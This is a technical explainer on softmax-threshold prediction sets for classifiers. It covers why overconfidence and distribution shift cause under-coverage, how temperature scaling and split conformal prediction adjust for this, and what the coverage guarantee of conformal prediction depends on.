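# Softmax-threshold prediction sets under distribution shift: why uncalibrated classifiers miss the true label more often than they say

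## What a softmax-threshold prediction set is and what it promises

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks a label for it from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on examples with known labels. Users often need more than a single label. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who has to rule out stomach cancer even when the classifier's most likely diagnosis is stomach ache. A list of possible diagnoses would help this doctor more than the top one alone. A prediction set is such a list, made for one input and meant to contain the true label with a stated probability, such as 90%. Statisticians write this probability as 1−α, where α is the share of misses the user will tolerate, so α = 0.10 for a 90% level.

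The easiest way to get the list is to use the classifier's own probabilities, adding labels from most to least probable until their probabilities sum to at least 90%. The result is a softmax-threshold set, named after the softmax function that produces the probabilities. Researchers also call it the "naive" set or "Simple Set", and in text generation it is known as "top-p".

### From raw outputs to probabilities

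The last layer of a classifying network produces one number per label. These raw outputs, or logits, can be negative or larger than one, and a higher number means a better match. The softmax function turns them into something that looks like a set of probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each raw output z and divides by the total over all K labels:

p(label i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

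Softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one because each is a share of the same total. This would hold even for a network with random parameters, and it does not determine how often a label with a softmax probability of 80% is the true one. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, describes reading these normalized outputs as probabilities as common practice, and adds that one should not expect them to match frequencies if the model is uncalibrated.

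The usual training objective gives some reason to hope that a network's probabilities will be accurate. It penalizes the network for giving the true label low probability, and in expectation the penalty is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities. But a network trains on a finite number of examples. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the penalty by pushing the probabilities of the top labels towards 100%. The network then becomes overconfident, giving those labels higher probabilities than the frequency with which they are correct.

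Softmax also discards the overall height of the raw outputs. Subtracting 5 from every raw output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input that matches every label poorly can appear as certain as one that matches a single label very well. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The network gave its top label a probability of 1.0 on the first image, where that label was right, and 0.998 on the second, where the true label ranked 27th. Although the probabilities were nearly identical, a measure of the overall height of the raw outputs was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second. A 90% softmax-threshold set for the second image would contain only the incorrect top label.

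### The rule on an easy and a hard input

As an algorithm the rule has three steps.

1. Sort the labels from most to least probable.
2. Add labels to the list in that order, keeping a running total of their probabilities.
3. Stop as soon as the total reaches 1−α, and return the list.

Suppose a classifier labels each photograph as one of five animals. For a sharp photograph of a dog, its raw outputs are 6.0 for dog, 2.0 for wolf, 1.0 for fox, 0.5 for cat and −1.0 for rabbit. For a blurred photograph of a grey animal, they are 2.0 for wolf, 1.8 for dog, 1.0 for fox, 0.0 for cat and −1.0 for rabbit. Softmax converts these outputs into the following probabilities.

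| Rank | Sharp photograph | Running total | Blurred photograph | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog 0.971 | 0.971 | wolf 0.422 | 0.422 |
| 2 | wolf 0.018 | 0.989 | dog 0.345 | 0.767 |
| 3 | fox 0.007 | 0.995 | fox 0.155 | 0.922 |
| 4 | cat 0.004 | 0.999 | cat 0.057 | 0.979 |
| 5 | rabbit 0.001 | 1.000 | rabbit 0.021 | 1.000 |

At the 90% level, the sharp photograph gets the list {dog}. The blurred one gets {wolf, dog, fox}, because wolf and dog add up to only 77%. Much of the rule's appeal is that harder inputs get longer lists.

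If a classifier's probabilities were correct, its 90% prediction sets would contain the true label at least 90% of the time. Exactly one label is correct, so the chance that a set contains it is the sum of the probabilities of the labels in the set. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, start from an imaginary oracle that knows the true probabilities. For an input whose labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the oracle lists two labels at the 90% level and one at the 50% level, which are the shortest fixed lists that reach those levels. Romano and colleagues point out that the sets lose any statistical guarantee when a network's estimates replace the true probabilities, because the estimates may be poor.

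Even with the oracle's perfect probabilities, the plain rule's list would contain the true label somewhat more often than stated, averaged over many inputs. In the sharp photograph, for example, the list stops at 97% because one label takes the total past 90%. Some researchers remove this excess by dropping the last label at random, with a probability that makes the average match the stated level. In the tests of Angelopoulos and colleagues, this randomized version differs from the plain one by at most one label per list. A modest excess over the stated level therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier's probabilities are wrong.

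### Coverage, set size and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases in a dataset whose prediction set contains the true label. If a user makes 90% sets for 1,000 photographs and 870 of them contain the true label, coverage is 87%, which is under-coverage by three percentage points. If 960 contained it, coverage would be 96%, which is over-coverage. Computing coverage requires the true labels, which users don't ordinarily have, so under-coverage can go unnoticed.

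Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a set of all the labels always contains the true one. Prediction sets are therefore also judged by their average number of labels, and at equal coverage smaller sets are better. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a third aim, adaptiveness, which means that hard inputs should get larger sets than easy ones. A procedure that always returned the top five labels might well reach 90% coverage, but users couldn't tell from its sets which inputs were hard.

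Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. In an example from Guo and colleagues (2017), out of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They grouped predictions by confidence level and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, but under 5 for LeNet, a much older and smaller design. Network designs have changed since then, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which vision transformers, a newer type of image network, tended to be better calibrated than older convolutional networks on data like their training data.

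The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by a single number T before applying softmax, so the probabilities become softmax(z/T). A T above 1 flattens them and a T below 1 sharpens them. The ranking of the labels doesn't change, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. T is set to the value that makes the true labels most probable on labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the sharp photograph of the dog gets 76% for dog, 10% for wolf and 6% for fox, and its 90% set grows from one label to three. In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the 16.5-point gap to 1.3 points, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still recommends it as the simplest and most effective correction after training.

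Guo and colleagues measured calibration only for the top label, but a prediction set also depends on the labels further down. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied temperature scaling to nine classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and then built 90% softmax-threshold sets. Coverage was between 88.5% and 89.6%, so the rule came close to its stated level on familiar data. But the sets were large, averaging between 10 and 75 labels depending on the classifier. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the rule having to collect the last few percent of probability from the tail, the hundreds of unlikely labels whose tiny probabilities are mostly noise. They call these sets "naive" even after temperature scaling, because the cutoff is still the stated level.

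### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assume that the training data, the held-out data and the data in use all come from the same distribution. Under distribution shift, that assumption fails because the data a system receives in use (the shifted data) differ from the data its developers used for training and calibration (the source data).

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning. For example, a bird classifier trained on photographs taken in summer daylight may have to classify images from a garden camera in winter fog. The birds and their names are the same, but the pictures look different.

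The frequency of the labels may change instead, which is called label shift. For example, a symptom checker might be trained on summer records, when few coughs were influenza, and used in January, when many are. Each illness still produces the same symptoms. But softmax outputs depend on both the input and the label frequencies in the training data, as Akhavan Attar and colleagues note, so in January the checker will tend to give influenza too low a probability.

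The problem is harder when the true label was missing from the classifier's training. If someone points a tree-identification app at a species that isn't on its list, softmax still divides all the probability among the species that are, so no cutoff can put the right name in the set. Akhavan Attar and colleagues give the example of a brain scan shown to a classifier of everyday photographs. At best, the set in such cases will be long enough to warn the user.

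Real-world distribution shifts seldom fit neatly into one of these kinds. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, study newly collected photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and new animal breeds under old species labels. They argue that formal models such as covariate shift do not describe these shifts accurately.

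### The same list with a learned cutoff

Split conformal prediction keeps the sorted list but chooses the stopping point using labelled examples held out from training. For each example, one records the running total of probability at which the true label enters the list. The cutoff, τ, is the total that would have been enough for 90% of the examples, adjusted slightly upward because the sample is finite. With 1,000 examples, one takes the 901st smallest total instead of the 900th. In an illustration from Angelopoulos and colleagues, sets holding 93% of the estimated probability cover 90% of the held-out cases, so the cutoff is 93%. For the blurred photograph above, that cutoff adds cat to the list. The cutoff can also be below 90%. *Quantifying Deep Learning Model Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a classifier for which a cutoff of 85% already covers 90% of the held-out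 cases, so stopping at 90% would make the lists longer than necessary. For new data of the same kind as the held-out examples, a theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1−α, however bad the classifier's probabilities are.

Three versions of the method recur in the experiments. APS (adaptive prediction sets), from Romano and colleagues, tunes the cutoff on the accumulated probability. RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty for each label beyond a certain rank, so low-ranked labels, whose probabilities are noisy, rarely enter the set. TPS (thresholded prediction sets) includes each label whose own probability passes a cutoff. It is also called LAC or HPS.

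The choice among them affects how large the sets are and which inputs they get wrong. In the ImageNet tests, all three had almost exactly 90% coverage. APS sets were slightly larger than the softmax-threshold sets, RAPS sets averaged 2 to 5 labels, and TPS sets were smaller still. But on images whose true label one of the classifiers ranked fourth to sixth, TPS sets contained that label only 23% of the time, compared with 68% for APS. Coverage is an average over all inputs, so a method with 90% coverage can still produce sets that are usually wrong for some group of inputs.

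### Why people use the uncorrected rule

A learned cutoff needs labelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used. Labelling takes money and expert time, and examples from a new hospital or camera may not exist yet. The uncorrected rule needs no labelled examples and takes one line of code. It is also the first rule most people would think of. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, introduces it as the straightforward strategy, then explains why it gives no guarantee. MAPIE, a Python library for prediction sets, includes it under the name "naive".

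Researchers have studied the rule most in image classification, but it is most widely used in text generation. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step softmax gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus or top-p sampling, which draws the next token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a widely used default, with p between 0.9 and 0.95. After "2 + 2 =" the set may hold only "4", and after "I enjoy eating" it may hold more than fifty tokens. The algorithm is the same as for photographs, but p serves a different purpose. A sentence usually has many acceptable continuations, and people set p to 0.9 to get varied and sensible text, so it hardly matters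 whether the set contains one true next word 90% of the time.

Coverage matters when a machine acts on the prediction set. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposes several next steps for a robot and scores them as answers to a multiple-choice question. If the prediction set holds one option, the robot carries it out, and if it holds more, the robot asks a person. Told to "place the bowl in the microwave" with a metal and a plastic bowl on the counter, the robot ought to ask. Ren and colleagues calibrate the cutoff in their own system and compare it with the softmax-threshold rule, which they call "Simple Set". With under-coverage, the robot may put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking, while over-coverage means a person has to answer questions that the robot did not need to ask.

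Someone who sets the level at 90% cannot tell from the sets alone which of these errors to expect, if either. Held-out examples can show this for data like the training data, but there may be none for the winter garden, the new hospital or the unfamiliar kitchen. The question is when, if ever, we can trust the stated level in those settings, and whether a cutoff learned from the old data is any more trustworthy.

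## Theory: why overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs becomes missed labels

The chance that a prediction set contains the true label is the sum of its labels' true probabilities. Those are unknown, so the softmax-threshold rule adds up the network's estimates instead. The difference between the two sums is exactly the error in the set's estimated coverage, and most of the theory concerns why this error grows on unfamiliar data.

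### The coverage identity

For a single input, let p_k be the softmax probability of label k, q_k the true probability of label k given that input, and C the prediction set.

- Overshoot is the claimed probability in the set beyond the stated level, or (sum of p_k over C) − (1−α).
- In-set overconfidence is claimed minus true probability, summed over the set, or the sum of (p_k − q_k) over C.

Coverage for this input is the sum of q_k over C, which equals the sum of p_k minus the sum of (p_k − q_k). The first of these sums is (1−α) plus the overshoot. Averaging over all inputs gives

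coverage = (1−α) + overshoot − in-set overconfidence

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier and any data, as long as all the averages are over the data on which people use the sets. A distribution shift can change the mix of inputs and the true probabilities q_k, but the network still computes p_k with the parameters it learned from the source data.

If the probabilities are right, the last term is zero and the promised coverage holds, as *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) also notes. Calibration is a slightly weaker condition that is also enough. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, call a classifier calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same full list of probabilities, every label occurs as often as the list states. Because the prediction set depends only on that list, this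 makes the average in-set overconfidence zero. Calibrating only the top label does not guarantee this, but researchers often settle for it because full calibration is hard to estimate when there are many labels.

The sets under-cover exactly when in-set overconfidence exceeds overshoot. Overshoot is at most 1 minus the stated level, because the claimed probability in a set cannot exceed 1. It can therefore offset at most ten percentage points of overconfidence at the 90% level and one at the 99% level, which makes high stated levels the easiest to miss.

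A prediction set with one label contains the true label only if the network's top prediction is correct. If a network gives its top label more than 95% probability on every input, every set has one label at both the 90% and 95% levels, so coverage equals accuracy. A network with 70% accuracy on the shifted data would then have 70% coverage at both levels.

The obvious estimate of a set's risk of missing the true label is one minus the total probability assigned to the labels in the set. *Reliable Narrowband Interference Detection via Backward Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes this estimate and warns that it is unreliable when the probabilities are miscalibrated. The identity shows that, on average, the estimate is too low by exactly the in-set overconfidence.

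### A worked example with three temperatures

Suppose a classifier assigns four labels softmax probabilities of 0.93, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 on a kind of unfamiliar input, where the true probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. At the 90% level, the prediction set contains only the first label, because 0.93 already exceeds 0.90. Overshoot is 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03, in-set overconfidence is 0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33, and coverage is 0.90 + 0.03 − 0.33 = 0.60.

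Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that one can apply temperature scaling without the raw outputs by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. The results for three temperatures are below.

| T | Softmax probabilities | Labels in set | Overshoot | In-set overconfidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930, 0.040, 0.020, 0.010 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.330 | 60% |
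| 1.3 | 0.853, 0.076, 0.045, 0.026 | 2 | 0.029 | 0.079 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.686, 0.142, 0.101, 0.071 | 3 | 0.029 | −0.021 | 95% |

With T = 2, the network is still overconfident about its top label, giving it 69% when its true probability is 60%. But the prediction set over-covers, because it also includes the second label, which the network gives 14% when its true probability is 25%. A calibration measure based only on the top label would show overconfidence and wrongly suggest that the set under-covers.

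Coverage for this input also rises in jumps, from 60% to 85% when the temperature T passes about 1.13, and from 85% to 95% when T passes about 1.5. Coverage stays below 90% until T passes that second value.

A temperature T fitted on data easier than the data in use can easily be too small. Mattei and Loureiro show that fitting chooses T so that, on the held-out examples, the average loss implied by the adjusted probabilities equals the average observed loss. Easier examples lower the observed loss, which lowers T. If the network gets every held-out example right, the best-fitting T is zero, so all the probability goes to the top label and every set has one member. Mattei and Loureiro suggest a simple protection, which is to forbid values of T below 1. This prevents the fit from adding confidence, but T can still be too small for harder data.

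*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) varied the temperature of an object detector in this way. It reports that the detector was slightly overconfident at T = 1 and best calibrated at T = 1.3. As lower temperatures made the detector more overconfident, the softmax-threshold sets fell below their 99% coverage target. Higher temperatures made it underconfident, and the sets grew to around 80 labels, nearly the full list. Only the temperature changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of calibration from other differences between datasets.

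### Why training leaves networks overconfident

A network's confidence in its top label depends on its margins, the gaps between the top raw output and each of the others. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) writes the relation as

confidence = 1 / [1 + sum of exp(−Δ_j)]

where Δ_j is the margin over label j. With two labels, a margin of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a margin of 4 gives 98%, and a margin of 6 gives 99.8%.

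A network that already labels its training examples correctly can keep lowering the loss by enlarging these margins. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) notes that when a classifier can separate the data perfectly, the usual loss has no minimum at any finite size of the raw outputs. Training therefore keeps increasing their size for as long as it runs.

The growth is harmless on the training examples, where accuracy is 100% and confidence approaches 100%, but not on other data. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer network through its training on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. The network was getting better at choosing labels but worse at estimating how likely they were to be correct. Deeper and wider networks had larger gaps between confidence and accuracy, and networks trained with more weight decay, a penalty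 on large parameters, had smaller ones. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features cause the gap.

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration while training a small network on CIFAR-10 with several training algorithms. The network trained with Muon had unusually large margins. Its calibration error was close to zero on the training images but stayed high on test images, where it was very confident about examples it got wrong. They propose that training enlarges the correct label's margin only for training examples, not for new images that the network misclassifies.

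Berta and colleagues split the loss on held-out data into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how well the network tells the classes apart. The two errors reached their lowest values at different times in training, so stopping at the lowest total loss was a compromise between them. They recommend training for refinement and correcting the probabilities afterwards. This gives better results on data like the held-out data, but calibration then depends on a correction that can stop working when the distribution shifts.

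None of this makes overconfidence inevitable. *No Free Efficiency* points out that larger margins worsen calibration only when confidence grows faster than correctness. Mattei and Loureiro also doubt that overfitting is the whole explanation, because calibration in logistic regression, a simple classifier that theorists can analyse exactly, does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows. The training account explains why many networks start out with very high confidence, but not whether they keep it on unfamiliar data.

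### How a shift separates confidence from accuracy

The simplest case is added noise, and here one can calculate the effect. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, analyses networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by averaging the features of each node's neighbours. With two labels, the network reduces to a single raw output t, whose sign gives the predicted label. For nodes with one label t follows a bell curve around +m, for the other a bell curve around −m, and both curves have variance s². Bayes' rule then gives

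confidence = σ(|t|), accuracy = σ(κ|t|), with κ = 2m/s²

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the two-label version of softmax. A network calibrated on the source data has κ = 1, so the two agree.

Noise in the features increases the variance s² but leaves m unchanged, so κ falls below 1 and the network becomes overconfident. If the variance doubles, κ is 0.5. The network still assigns 95% confidence to an input with a raw output of 3, but it is right on only 82% of such inputs. At a confidence of exactly 90%, where a 90% set first shrinks to one label, accuracy is 75%. Dividing all the raw outputs by T = 1/κ = 2 would fully correct the probabilities.

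The same network becomes underconfident instead if the new graph links nodes of the same label more often than the old one did, because averaging over neighbours then gives a cleaner signal and κ rises above 1. A single temperature T works only if κ is the same throughout the data, so no single value is right when only half the nodes are noisy.

Bahi derived these formulas for a linear network and then added increasing amounts of noise to five real graphs. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew on all five. On one graph, it went from 7 points of underconfidence to 57 points of overconfidence, but on another, where accuracy was 97%, it barely changed. Bahi calls the added noise covariate shift, though it also changes how well the measured features predict the label.

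Label shift can cause under-coverage even when the probabilities were correct on the source data. Suppose the symptom checker, trained on summer records, correctly gives a cough with certain symptoms a 92% chance of being a cold and an 8% chance of being influenza. Its 90% set is {cold}. In January, influenza is ten times as common relative to colds as in summer. By Bayes' rule, the odds of influenza rise from 8:92 to 80:92, so the true probability of a cold falls to about 53%. The checker still gives a cold 92% for the same symptoms and returns {cold}, which now misses the true label nearly half the time.

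### Features that stop predicting the label

Photographs rarely change in ways as simple as added noise. A more common worry is that a network has learned to rely on something that happened to accompany the label in the training data, such as the background behind an animal. Yilmaz and Heckel study this in a two-feature model from Nagarajan and colleagues (2021).

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x_inv, always has the same sign as the label, and its magnitude is uniformly distributed over a fixed interval. The second feature, x_sp, is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability p. On the source data, p is between one half and one, so x_sp helps predict the label but is sometimes wrong. The shift changes only p. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds the two features with weights w_inv and w_sp and applies softmax.

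A classifier with w_sp = 0 would never make a mistake under any p, but training on a finite sample doesn't find it. Few training examples have an x_sp that contradicts the label, and those few are unlikely to include the ones where x_inv is closest to zero. The classifier can therefore put some weight on x_sp and still fit every training example. It then makes errors on new inputs where x_sp points to the wrong label and x_inv is too close to zero to outweigh it.

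With two labels, a set misses the true label only when it contains the top label alone and that label is wrong. If w_sp is positive, this can happen only where x_sp disagrees with the label, in a share 1−p of the inputs. The shift changes the size of this share but not the distribution of inputs within it, so for a fixed cutoff the miss rate is proportional to 1−p. If x_sp disagrees with the label in 5% of the source data and 50% of the shifted data, the sets miss the true label ten times as often after the shift.

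Little of this appears in the network's confidence. For example, suppose the size of x_inv ranges from 0 to 2 and both weights are 6.

| | Source data (p = 0.95) | Shifted data (p = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| Coverage of 90% softmax-threshold sets | 98.4% | 84.2% |

Average confidence falls by only 5 points, while accuracy falls by more than 22. Confidence falls because the two features contradict each other more often and the raw outputs partly cancel. But the network is as confident on any given input as it was before the shift, since nothing in the input shows that x_sp is no longer useful. The 90% sets over-cover on the source data and under-cover on the shifted data, so a check on the source data would not have revealed the problem.

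Yilmaz and Heckel use the model to study conformal sets, and a cutoff calibrated on the source data fails in it for the same reason. The model is much simpler than an image classifier, but it shows that confidence can stop matching accuracy after a shift even when every picture still looks ordinary.

### Very far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, was for years a standard part of image classifiers. People often cite the theorem as proof that neural networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

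The argument goes as follows.

1. A network made of linear layers, ReLU units and pooling divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every raw output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Pick an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number λ. Because there are finitely many regions, the point λx eventually enters one of them and never leaves.
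3. From then on, the difference between any two raw outputs changes at a constant rate as λ grows. Unless the rate is exactly zero, the difference grows without limit.
4. Softmax turns an unlimited difference into a probability that approaches 1 for one label.

The theorem requires that no two labels have identical linear parts in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since an ordinarily trained network would hardly ever violate it. For almost every x and any small ε, some λ then gives one label a probability of at least 1−ε. A 90% softmax-threshold set there has one member, so its coverage equals the network's accuracy that far from the training data. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because the difference between logits still grows without limit after it is divided by T. Softmax alone does not cause the problem, since the same paper proves that radial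 basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples, give all labels nearly equal probability far from those examples.

The theorem is of little use for the shifts that matter in practice. It guarantees that a suitable λ exists but not that it is small, and pixel values have a fixed range, so scaling an image by λ may take it outside that range. Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. Winter fog, if anything, reduces contrast rather than multiplying pixel values by a large number. The proof also requires a piecewise linear network, which excludes transformers because of their attention layers.

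Experiments on realistic unfamiliar inputs often show the opposite tendency. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with shifts that included corrupted photographs, sketches and product reviews by people who were not in the training data. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved closer to a constant, roughly the frequency of each label in that data. They traced this to the network's inner layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input dominated the output. The pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

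The two results are compatible because they cover different inputs. Hein and colleagues let the input grow without bound, while the other paper's theory limits inputs to a length of at most 1, and its experiments use ordinary pictures and text.

A network that reverted fully to the label frequencies would still achieve its stated coverage, as long as those frequencies hadn't changed. With 1,000 equally common labels, it would give each a probability of 0.1%, so its 90% set would contain 900 labels. That set would include the true label 90% of the time, but it would be too large to be useful. Most shifts lie between familiar data and this limit, where coverage depends on whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. Kang and colleagues measured how close the predictions came to the label frequencies, not how they compared with accuracy. Their finding is good evidence that confidence usually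 falls on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that confidence falls far enough to maintain coverage.

### Two kinds of doubt in one number

Softmax probabilities can be low for an ambiguous input, such as a blurred animal that might be a wolf or a dog, and high for one that the network has no basis for judging. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Pearce and colleagues (2021), who found that softmax confidence fails to flag unfamiliar inputs mainly because they produce nearly the same values in the network's final layer as familiar ones. The softmax outputs must then be nearly the same too, so no adjustment to them can tell the two kinds of input apart. Pearce and colleagues found that extreme confidence far from the training data, as in the theorem about ReLU networks, was a less important cause.

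In other cases, the overall height of the raw outputs does indicate a problem, but softmax discards it. Akhavan Attar and colleagues found that across the CIFAR-100 test images, this height tended to be lower the further down the true label ranked. They use it to rescale the scores in conformal prediction, which in effect gives each input its own cutoff, looser where the height is low. This can make sets larger on unfamiliar inputs. It cannot help when an input's final-layer values look familiar, because the raw outputs are computed from those values.

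Temperature scaling has the same limitation in a stronger form. It depends only on the softmax probabilities, as Mattei and Loureiro's formula shows, so two inputs with the same probabilities get the same prediction set at every temperature, even if confidence is justified for only one of them.

### Labels that are not on the list

No cutoff can put a label into a set if the classifier doesn't know it, so

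coverage ≤ 1 − (probability that the true label is missing from the list)

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that when conformal sets are built from the labels seen so far, coverage can fall below the stated level by as much as the probability of a new label. The paper's example is a standard statistical model in which new labels keep appearing, with probability θ/(θ + n) after n examples. For θ = 100 and n = 100, half of all new cases have a new label, so coverage cannot exceed 50%, although the stated level is 90%. After 900 examples the limit rises to 90%, but to reach it the sets would have to include the true label every time that label is a known one.

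The old and new cases in this example come from the same source, so there is no distribution shift. The sample is too small to include all the labels. A shift that brings in new species or diseases lowers the limit further.

The identity gives the same result. Softmax distributes a total of 1 over the known labels, but if 5% of cases have an unknown label, the true probabilities of the known labels add up to only 0.95, so even a set containing every known label has an in-set overconfidence of 0.05. To cover 90% of all cases, sets would need to cover almost 95% of the cases with known labels. Xie and colleagues propose adding a "joker" to the set when a statistical test cannot rule out a new label. This can restore the guarantee for data from the same source, but the joker indicates only that the label may be new, not what it is.

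### The size of the loss

Anyone can compute the overshoot from unlabelled data in a new setting. Computing in-set overconfidence also requires the true probabilities, or enough labelled examples to estimate their sum. The unlabelled inputs do not determine it, because the network's top labels for the same collection of photographs could be nearly all correct or half wrong. Yilmaz and Heckel therefore say that guaranteeing coverage from unlabelled examples is impossible in general. It is possible in their two-feature model only because they know in advance that only p can change.

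Bahi shows how important such knowledge is. On simulated graphs, where the form of the shift was known, the formula predicted the best temperature with an average error of 0.11. On real graphs, the method had to estimate the network's accuracy from unlabelled data. For a graph of Amazon products, it estimated 81% when the true accuracy was 38%. The resulting temperature raised the calibration error from 8.5 to 43.2 points, whereas a temperature fitted with the true labels lowered it to 2.4. Penso reports that methods for calibrating image classifiers without labels from the new setting also often fail when that setting differs greatly from the old one.

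## Theory: what a calibrated cutoff guarantees, and what shift takes away

Unlike temperature scaling, which is meant to correct a network's probabilities, split conformal prediction corrects only the cutoff, so it works without any estimate of how overconfident the network is. The proof of its guarantee is short, and the step that fails under distribution shift is easy to identify.

### The procedure

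APS, the version based on accumulated probability, gives each possible label y of an input x a score:

s(x, y) = total softmax probability of the labels ranked above y

For the blurred photograph of the grey animal, the scores are 0 for wolf, 0.422 for dog, 0.767 for fox, 0.922 for cat and 0.979 for rabbit. The cutoff comes from n labelled examples kept out of training.

1. Compute the score of the true label for each held-out example.
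2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the cutoff τ̂, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new input, list every label whose score is at most τ̂.

With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the rank is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the list for the blurred photograph is {wolf, dog, fox, cat}.

With eight held-out examples, the cutoff for a 90% level would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets the cutoff to infinity in such cases, so the prediction set contains every label. Informative sets therefore require at least nine examples at the 90% level and at least 99 at the 99% level.

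### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose a new example comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones. Its true label also has a score, although the user can't compute it without knowing the label. Nothing distinguishes the new example from the others except that it came last, so every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Statisticians call this property exchangeability, and independent draws from one distribution always have it.

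If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100, so it has a 90% chance of having a rank of 90 or less. If it does, at most 89 held-out scores lie below it, so it doesn't exceed the 90th smallest of them and the list includes the true label. If its rank is 91 or more, it exceeds the 90th smallest held-out score and the list misses the true label. Coverage is therefore exactly 90%. For other values of n, rounding up the rank adds at most 1/(n+1) to coverage.

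The argument doesn't depend on the probabilities being accurate, so the guarantee would hold even for a network with random parameters, though its lists would be very long. But the held-out examples must be new to the network. A network usually ranks the true label higher on its training examples than on new ones, so scores from the training examples would give too low a cutoff.

Ties between scores can only raise coverage. They are common here because every correctly classified example scores exactly 0. If a network is right on 95% of examples and the target coverage is 90%, the cutoff, which is the 90th smallest of 99 scores, will usually be 0. Each list then contains only the top label, and coverage is 95%. Dropping the last label at random removes this excess. This is equivalent to adding a random fraction of each label's probability to its score. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that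 coverage then lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1).

### Two kinds of average

The 90% is an average over possible sets of held-out examples as well as over new inputs. One set of 99 examples may be unusually easy, which makes the cutoff too low for later inputs. For independent examples without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting coverage in their textbook. With n = 99, it is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With n = 999, the standard deviation is a little under 1 point. Coverage in an experiment with a hundred calibration examples can therefore fall two or three points short of 90% without any distribution shift.

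Covariate shift changes only the mix of inputs, but that can change a method's average coverage. A method with 90% coverage on every input would keep it under any covariate shift, but the same textbook proves that no useful method can guarantee this for all possible data. When any exact input has zero probability of recurring, such a method would have to include each label at least 90% of the time for every input. With 1,000 labels, its lists would average at least 900 labels.

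The proof relies on the fact that a finite sample cannot rule out rare exceptions. An input x might always have an unexpected label y. If x is rare enough, the held-out examples will almost never include it, so they will look the same whether or not the exception exists. A method that must cover the exception therefore has to list y for x nearly as often when there is no exception. The same reasoning applies to every x and y.

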